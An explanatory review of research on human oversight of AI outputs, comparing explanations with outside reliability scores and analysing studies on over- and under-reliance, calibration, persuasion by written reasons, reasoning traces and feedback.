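# Explanations or outside trust scores: how an overseer should decide when to rely on an AI output

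## What does an overseer have to decide about a single AI output?

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's outputs before or while anyone acts on them. Much of this work is judging single outputs, such as a diagnosis, a block of code, or a verdict on whether a sentence is true. The overseer, usually a person but sometimes another system, can use an explanation, an outside score, or both. An explanation is an account of why the model gave the output. An outside score is a number or flag about the output's reliability that comes from a procedure separate from the model.

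Suppose a radiologist judges a knee MRI scan normal and then sees an AI output that indicates a lesion. She can accept the AI's answer or override it and keep her own diagnosis. She can also review further by going back to earlier scans or asking a colleague, which takes time away from the next patient.

Overseers cannot take the third option very often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves. People cannot approve every action, so they have to save their decisions for points chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. People can also accept an output without being able to assess it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points to coding agents that ask a person to approve or deny a command when that person has no realistic way to assess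 the consequences in the time available. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the ideal as feedback on a single output that is as good as the person could give if she understood all the system's reasons for it and had unlimited ability to reflect. A working overseer has neither that understanding nor that ability, and needs an easier way to tell when to doubt an output.

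### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output and under-reliance means rejecting a right one, but researchers count these errors in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a broad count, ten used a narrower one and two used a third scheme. The broad count uses only the AI's answer and the person's final decision. The narrow count, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also uses the person's initial answer. It excludes every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because if both were wrong, the AI did not lead the person to abandon a right answer.

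Real decisions show how much this matters. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors answered first, then saw an AI's answer, then gave a final one. In one of them, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI. Their decisions fall into eight groups:

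| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Decisions | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | over-reliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | appropriate | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | appropriate | appropriate |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | over-reliance | over-reliance |
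| right | wrong | right | 202 | appropriate | appropriate |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | under-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | 947 | appropriate | left out |

On the broad count the radiologists over-relied 103 times, on the narrow count 21 times. Under-reliance was the larger problem either way.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each accepted answer turned out right. That method treats all mistakes alike, whether the AI had been slightly or much more likely than the person to be right. It also fails to distinguish following the AI too often or too seldom overall from following it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. They define the level of reliance as how often a person adopts the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree, and they compare that level with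 what an ideal reasoner would choose on the same information. Any loss that remains after that comparison comes from failing to tell the cases where the person should follow the AI from those where they shouldn't. In the knee study, the radiologists and the AI disagreed 507 times, and the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 67 of them, or 13%. The AI was right in 284 of the 507, so the radiologists would have done better by switching every time.

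The usual aim of pairing people with AI is complementarity, which means that the two together are more accurate than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two possible answers, the pair can settle on one that neither had proposed. The knee radiologists and the AI did not achieve complementarity. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the pair 77%.

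Campagner and colleagues prove a test for cases like this. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final answer differs from the AI's only when the person initially disagreed with it. Then the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. The radiologists' overrides were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so the pair was less accurate than the AI alone. In three of the seven studies, the pair was more accurate than either alone, and in all three the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI alone. None of the seven shows doctors improving on an AI that was more accurate than they were.

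### Why the average does not settle the case

Schemmer and colleagues explain when it is correct to always go with whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. This policy works if the AI's errors are random, with no pattern that anyone could detect, because looking at cases one by one then gains nothing. If some of the errors are systematic, a person may be able to spot them, and the policy would ignore that knowledge.

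An overseer who always relies on the same source can lose a lot of accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 items from oversight work, such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans, to an AI model and to committees of three people. The model was right on 65.3% of the items and the committees on 62.5%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of all items, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, about thirteen points more than the model alone. To gain those points, an explanation or trust score would have to help the overseer identify the items where the sources differ and which one is right, because the averages don't show this.

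### What counts as an explanation and what counts as an outside score

Explanations include highlighted features, similar examples, written reasons and the model's own reasoning trace. The overseer reads the explanation and judges for herself whether the output is sound. With an outside score, someone has done part of that judging in advance by building a procedure and, ideally, checking it on cases with known answers. The overseer then receives the procedure's result for the current case.

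A model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer or the certainty it states in words, is a score but not an outside one, because the model that may have made the mistake also produces the score. The same is true of asking a model the same question fifty times and counting how often its answers agree, since the count uses only that model's answers.

A probe is harder to categorize because it is a small classifier that estimates a property, such as likely error, from the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Shi and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's internal state at the end of that answer. But a probe counts as an outside score because people train it separately from the model, using answers they know to be right or wrong, and run it separately.

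Similar past cases can serve as an explanation or as an outside score. If the radiologist sees ten earlier scans that resemble this one, she has an explanation to weigh. If she is instead told that eight of those ten patients had a lesion, she has a score. A reasoning trace is also an explanation when a person reads it, but it can be turned into an outside score by a monitor, a separate system that reads traces and flags suspicious ones.

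According to a footnote in Guo and colleagues, an ideal reasoner who sees the case and the AI's answer gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation only repackages what is in those two things. Much the same is true of a score calculated from the case, since the ideal reasoner already knows how often the AI fails on similar cases. Real overseers don't know this, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given explanation or score makes up for that lack of knowledge.

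### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two senses. It is calibrated if about 80% of the outputs it rates at 80% are right, and likewise for other ratings. It discriminates if right outputs get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right output scores above every wrong one.

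Suppose an AI answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. Score A rates every answer at 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help an overseer choose which answers to doubt. Score B rates 70 answers at 99%, of which 65 are right, and the other 30 at 90%, of which only 15 are right. It is poorly calibrated, since half of the answers rated at 90% are wrong. Yet its AUROC is 0.78, and an overseer who checked only the 30 lower-rated answers would find 15 of the 20 errors. For comparison, Shi and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.73 for the confidence Anthropic's Sonnet stated in its own answers and 0.68 for Google's Gemini.

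Score B can also easily be calibrated by relabelling 99% as 93% and 90% as 50%, which leaves the same 30 answers at the bottom. No relabelling can fix Score A. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, make the general point that developers can often correct calibration afterwards, but improving discrimination usually requires changing the model itself. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes a common rescaling method that, like the relabelling of Score B, keeps the scores in the same order, so any rule that hands over everything below a certain rank selects the same cases as before.

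Discrimination can even outweigh accuracy. Li and Steyvers showed mathematically that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply, and they confirmed this with 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. Calibration still matters, because their rule for combining two parties is to follow whichever is more likely to be right on the case at hand. Applying that rule requires confidence scores that match the actual chance of being right. A reviewer who would be right 70% of the time should take over an AI answer that has a 50% chance of being right, but not one that has a 93% chance.

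### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose the overseer now uses Score B to flag cases. The AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the overseer would be right on 70 if she worked alone. She accepts the 70 higher-rated answers without checking them and decides the 30 flagged cases herself.

| Flag and reviewer | Right among the 70 accepted | Right among the 30 reviewed | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
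| Flag contains 15 of the 20 errors, reviewer 70% accurate on flagged cases | 65 | 21 | 86 |
| Random flag, reviewer 70% accurate on flagged cases | 56 | 21 | 77 |
| Flag contains 15 of the 20 errors, reviewer 50% accurate on flagged cases | 65 | 15 | 80 |

In the top row, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall still raises the number of correct answers from 80 to 86. If she is equally accurate on the AI's right and wrong answers, she corrects an average of 10.5 of the 15 errors in the flagged group and makes 4.5 of the 15 right answers wrong, for a net gain of six.

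The random flag lowers accuracy because it catches only six errors on average. Most of the cases that reach the reviewer were already right, and she introduces more errors than she corrects. With random selection, the pair's accuracy always falls on a straight line between the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) draws its baseline this way. With 30% of cases going to the reviewer, the line gives 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77.

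The flag is as good in the bottom row as in the top row, but the flagged cases are hard for the reviewer too. She gets half of them right, the same share as the AI, so her review doesn't improve accuracy.

All three rows follow from one formula. The gain over the AI alone equals the share of cases flagged, multiplied by the difference between the reviewer's accuracy and the AI's accuracy on those cases. So a signal, whether an explanation or a score, can improve on the AI only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones and the overseer is more accurate than the AI on the outputs it leads her to doubt.

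In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI rate whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. The researchers then handed the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident to the human raters, who were right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain of 1.6 points equals the share of sentences handed over (14.6%) times the 10.8-point gap in accuracy on them. People also found these sentences harder than the rest, but the method worked because the AI's accuracy fell much further than theirs. The signal here was the AI's own confidence, but the same arithmetic applies to any signal, including an outside trust score.

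Low confidence does not always identify the cases where handing over to a second model would help. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studied pairs of models in which the second takes over when the first has low confidence. In the settings where this worked badly, low confidence was a poor guide to when the first model was wrong and the second right.

The difficulty remains even when the person and the AI are both calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose each gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns the two numbers into one answer. Unless the rule practically always follows the same party, there are situations in which it does worse than the less accurate of the two. This is because an AI's 95% is an average over all the cases it rates at 95%, and it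 may be right far less often in those where the person disagrees. The only safe exception is to follow the other party when it is completely certain and calibrated, so one workable arrangement is to leave the decision with one party and let the other overrule only obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for anything more ambitious requires data on how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth, which means past cases that both have judged and for which somebody knows the right answer.

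## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

If an explanation helps an overseer tell right outputs from wrong ones, she will accept more of the right ones, fewer of the wrong ones, or both. If it is merely persuasive, she will accept more outputs whether they are right or wrong. Her accuracy may still go up, because an AI worth using is right most of the time. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations helped her tell right from wrong or just persuaded her to accept more.

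### How explanations are made

Feature attribution splits a prediction into contributions from each input. Suppose a school uses a simple model to predict students' final marks, with 50 as the pass mark:

mark = 50 + 2 × weekly study hours − 1 × absences − 8 × classes failed before

The model predicts a mark of 53 for the average student, who studies six hours a week, has five absences and has failed 0.5 classes. For one student, it predicts 46, a fail. To explain the seven-point shortfall, the method multiplies each weight by the difference between this student's value and the average.

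| Feature | This student | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 3 | 6 | +2 | −6 |
| Absences | 10 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Failed classes | 0 | 0.5 | −8 | +4 |

A teacher who reads this might know that the student spent five of those days in hospital and kept up with the work. She can add back the five points the model took off for absences, which raises the mark to 51, a pass.

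In most models, though, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, handles this by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the prediction. For images, the usual equivalent is a heat map of the regions that most affected the answer.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, if an AI predicts that a student will fail, two more hours of study a week or four fewer absences might raise the predicted mark to 50, a pass. A counterfactual can expose an error when the change shouldn't matter, for instance if a different postcode would turn the predicted fail into a pass.

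Explanations by example show the user the past cases most similar to the current one, either in their inputs or in how the model represents them internally. If the AI calls a spot on a scan a lesion, but the spot looks nothing like the past lesions shown next to it, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the output.

Language models can also write explanations in prose, for example when a model is given a question and an answer and asked to argue that the answer is correct. A different model may have produced the answer. A reasoning trace, by contrast, is text that a model generates before its answer, so a reader may hope to find the step where the model went wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, warn that traces do not reliably reflect the computation behind an answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users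 what appear to be summaries instead of the full traces.

### From why the model answered to whether it is right

All of these methods describe, at best, why the model gave its output. To judge whether the output is right, the overseer needs knowledge of her own. The three attributions in the school example would be the same whether the student went on to pass or fail. The teacher could correct the prediction only because she knew about the hospital stay, which was not in the explanation.

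A wrong answer can come with reasons that are mostly true. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless but unusual mole that an AI classified as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A language model justified the diagnosis by noting, among other things, that the mole was asymmetrical. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but most patients, unlike dermatologists, would not know that harmless moles of this type can be irregular too.

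In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's view that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

Explanations should therefore be most useful to people with some knowledge of the subject, who could not have found the answer themselves but might recognise a bad step in the reasoning. People who can solve the case themselves don't need an explanation, and people who know nothing about the subject can't check one.

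### How much explanations add on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and different groups received different kinds of support. People who saw an AI's answer and an explanation did much better than people who worked alone, with a standardised effect of 0.52. The effect was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) when they were compared with people who saw just the AI's answer, so most of the benefit seems to come from the answer rather than the explanation.

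A standardised effect is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. Suppose people who see only the AI's answers get 70% of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of ten points. If adding explanations had an effect of 0.09, the average would rise to 70.9%, or about one more right decision in every 110. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations did nothing. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

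Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they left anyone out of the analysis. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure is not statistically significant, since its confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.14) includes zero.

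The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The estimates for examples and counterfactuals are imprecise, so one type could still be somewhat better than another. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well the form of an explanation fits the task.

The small average in Haag's data partly reflects large benefits in some studies offsetting large harms in others, but five unusual results account for most of the variation beyond chance. Without them, the average is 0.10 and the remaining results are fairly consistent. So the kinds of explanations researchers have usually tested seem to make little difference in most settings, at least to overall accuracy.

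### The persuasion effect

Xu and colleagues analyzed the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's decisions without AI.

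| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With reasons written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The similar images show one way this can happen. They all had the diagnosis the AI predicted, so they could only support its prediction. Written reasons helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. The overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, written reasons did more harm than the bare prediction, and that difference was significant.

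Written reasons helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gains and losses would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 58%. Below that, the reasons would do net harm, even though people would be judging individual cases as well as before.

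The people who gained the most from following the AI were also the easiest to mislead. Xu and colleagues compared participants who were never right when the AI was wrong with those who were right at least once. Without AI, the first group was 65.8% accurate and the second 72.5%.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the written reasons were. In their preregistered experiment, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw reasons written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

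Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People shown neutral reasons followed the AI significantly more often than people shown only the prediction. Extremely persuasive reasons had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as acceptance of right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it.

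The same thing happened with a task closer to ordinary office work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people decide which of 48 proposals should advance. The proposals came from a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the participants were experts. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

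Both groups with AI made better decisions than the people who worked alone. Written reasons made screeners follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendations. Screeners were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, and Lane and colleagues found some evidence that the reasons led them to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. Screeners agreed more often with reasons that were more persuasive and more consistent across the judging criteria.

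*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a newer version of the study with a less favourable result for explanations. In that version, recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with reasons. A screener's rejection counted as wrong if an independent expert panel would have advanced the proposal. The panel is a reasonable standard, but it can't establish which ventures would have succeeded, and experts may undervalue unconventional ideas too.

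### A test where half the answers are wrong

Palod and colleagues studied the middle group of readers, who know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They gave high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each, taken from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model whose reasoning traces are public, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every judgment they got right.

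Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterward.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
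| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group with no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge had no way to judge a bare answer. That may explain the high figure, but it does not support the claim that explanations increased false trust.

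The claim has little more support if false trust means accepting a larger share of the wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument raised that share, by 3.8 points, or about four more of the roughly one hundred wrong answers. The trace left it unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points. So in this experiment, traces seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the two-sided arguments did.

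In Palod and colleagues' figures, both the two-sided arguments and the summaries led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summaries did so to a smaller degree. Palod and colleagues also describe the two-sided arguments as the only explanation that had both effects. The two-sided arguments did reduce acceptance of wrong answers the most. This makes sense because knowing why a model gave an answer is different from knowing whether it is right. An argument against the answer can raise an objection the reader would not have thought of, which gives her some of the knowledge she was missing.

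All of these differences could be due to chance. With about 200 judgments in each group, the gain from 53.8% to 60.4% has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and that margin would be wider if it accounted for each person making eight of the judgments. With only 25 people per group, a study can reliably detect only effects many times larger than Haag's average.

The choice between a trace and two-sided arguments would also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI were right 80% of the time and people's acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong answers stayed the same. Readers of traces would then judge 69% of the answers correctly, and readers of two-sided arguments 65%. People would probably trust a more accurate AI more, but reading explanations would help only if readers judged more than 80% of the answers correctly, since they could reach 80% by accepting every answer.

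Before seeing each answer, participants rated how well they knew the problem. When they said they knew the solution, people who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, and no explanation improved on that. When they thought they might solve the problem given time, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 64% with arguments for and against. One would expect an explanation to help most in these cases, although the subgroups are small. When they had no idea how to solve the problem, accuracy was highest with the trace, at 59%, compared with 47% for the answer alone.

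People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful 83% of the time and the traces only 57%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Traces that seemed clear made people more confident but not more accurate, and confusing ones may have served as a useful warning.

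### How briefly people read

People have to read an explanation with some care to spot a flaw in it, and participants in these experiments had little time. Palod and colleagues expected them to take about 20 minutes for all eight problems and two sets of survey questions. That is at most two and a half minutes per problem, enough to read about 600 words at an ordinary speed. Reasoning traces for problems this hard can be thousands of words long, so anyone who kept to that schedule must have skimmed the longer ones.

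To keep people from skipping the reasons, Marusich and colleagues made the text appear word by word and hid the response buttons until it was complete. On average, the words still appeared about four times faster than most people read. Most participants finished 26 decisions, the instructions and several questionnaires within 20 minutes, which leaves less than 46 seconds per decision. The people who saw extremely persuasive reasons took longer to respond once the text was complete, but their decisions were no more accurate.

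The proposal study suggests that when people read this way, they stop looking for problems in the proposal because the checking already seems to have been done. According to a passage that Wright quotes from the newer version, written reasons suppress useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Attention varies with the case, at least among specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists fixated on more points when they disagreed with the AI or when the lesion was complex.

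### Readers who know the subject

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations in terms dermatologists use raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the AI's answer alone. The same 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, so the gain, though statistically significant, amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist.

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name a skin disease from a photograph. The AI's prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 25.8 points, and a prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly lowered accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. But the physicians had named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without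 AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise protects people, because the students followed the AI more often than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

Physicians who received written reasons were worse at resisting the AI's errors if they saw its output before making their own diagnosis. The share who never correctly diagnosed a case that the AI got wrong was 19 percentage points higher in this group than among those who made their own diagnosis first.

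Explanations can also make expert readers too suspicious to benefit. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, asked 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI less afterwards but performed no better. They tended to apply their own criteria, and seeing where the AI drew its boundaries may have made the cases seem more ambiguous. Raising or lowering trust equally in right and wrong outputs doesn't help people tell them apart.

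The most favourable result for written explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

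Part of that gain may come from GPT-4 giving better answers. Asking it to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses, and it got 80% of the cases right that way, compared with 75% otherwise. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% without it, and the difference was not significant. But they point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's support mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

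The radiologists accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, roughly the same share as when they saw little or no explanation. When GPT-4 instead listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and its first choice was wrong, they adopted that choice between 63% and 80% of the time.

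## When do explanations help, and what can they do that a score cannot?

In a typical experiment on decisions with AI, people judge about 30 cases in one sitting and never learn which ones they got right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that such experiments underestimate what people and AI can achieve together. Without seeing the right answers, people cannot find out which explanations tend to come with mistakes.

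### Learning the right answer afterwards

Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They recorded which experiments gave feedback. Only ten of the studies did, nearly always by showing the right answer after each case. They then compared each pair's performance with the better of the person or the AI alone, in standardised units like Haag's. A positive number means the pair did better (complementarity).

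| What people saw | With feedback (95% interval) | Without feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI output and explanation | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI output without explanation | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

The interval around +0.30 includes zero, so explanations with feedback may not produce complementarity. There is somewhat better evidence that the two figures for explanations differ. Berger and colleagues estimate the gap at 0.60, with a 97% probability that it is above zero.

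The −0.31 compares the human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone, whereas Haag's small positive average compares people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the AI's answer. The −0.31 therefore does not mean that explanations did harm, because a pair can gain a little from an explanation and still do worse than the AI alone.

Feedback could make an explanation more useful. Suppose the teacher in the school example finds out every student's actual mark at the end of each term. After a few terms, she may notice that the model is usually too pessimistic when it takes off many points for absences. A large deduction for absences then gives her a reason to doubt the prediction, even if she knows nothing else about the student. She has learned from experience roughly what the builder of an outside score would work out in advance from past cases.

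However, this is a correlation across studies. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The +0.30 comes from 24 estimates in at most five publications, compared with 148 estimates for explanations without feedback. One of those publications, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), supplied three of the seven tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for a pair to beat both. The pairs beat both even when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so explanations can't account for that result.

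When Berger and colleagues added the earlier meta-analysis's other variables to their model, the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes some alternative interpretations less likely, but there are too few publications to rule them out. An experiment that randomised both feedback and explanations could do so.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Feedback helps with later cases. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with the current case only if it lets the person verify the answer. Their example is an AI that says a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Solutions to many mathematical puzzles also take very long to find but little time to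 check.

Most explanations do not work like this. Fok and Weld describe an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the AI was right. Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone.

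Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five where it did, the human and AI together were more accurate than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the studies' results were already public.

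The 100 cases from earlier show how much a reliable check would help. The AI is right on 80, and the overseer would be right on 70 by herself. Suppose deciding a case takes her ten minutes, and an explanation lets her tell in one minute, without error, whether the AI's answer is right. She checks all 100 answers, accepts the 80 right ones and works out the other 20 herself. If she gets 70% of those right, the total is 94. This takes 300 minutes, the same as deciding the 30 cases that Score B flagged, which gave a total of 86.

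An explanation can let the overseer be certain about a single case. A score of 90% leaves her unsure whether this case is one of the exceptions, but if she is shown a path through a maze, she can check whether it crosses a wall. The advantage depends on how long checking takes. If each check took nine minutes, she would need 1,100 minutes, more than it would take to decide every case without the AI.

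*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, some people saw only the AI's choice of exit, and others also saw its path. On small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no notable difference to over-reliance. On the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate.

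In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the path was easier to check, for example when a change of colour marked where it went through a wall. They accepted more when the path came as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance. So people who skip an explanation may have judged that reading it is not worth the effort.

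The mazes were a favourable test for explanations, though, because whenever the AI was wrong, its path visibly went through a wall. Many real errors come with explanations that have no such visible flaw.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024). They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a biography without the AI. On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong answers. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have increased over-reliance.

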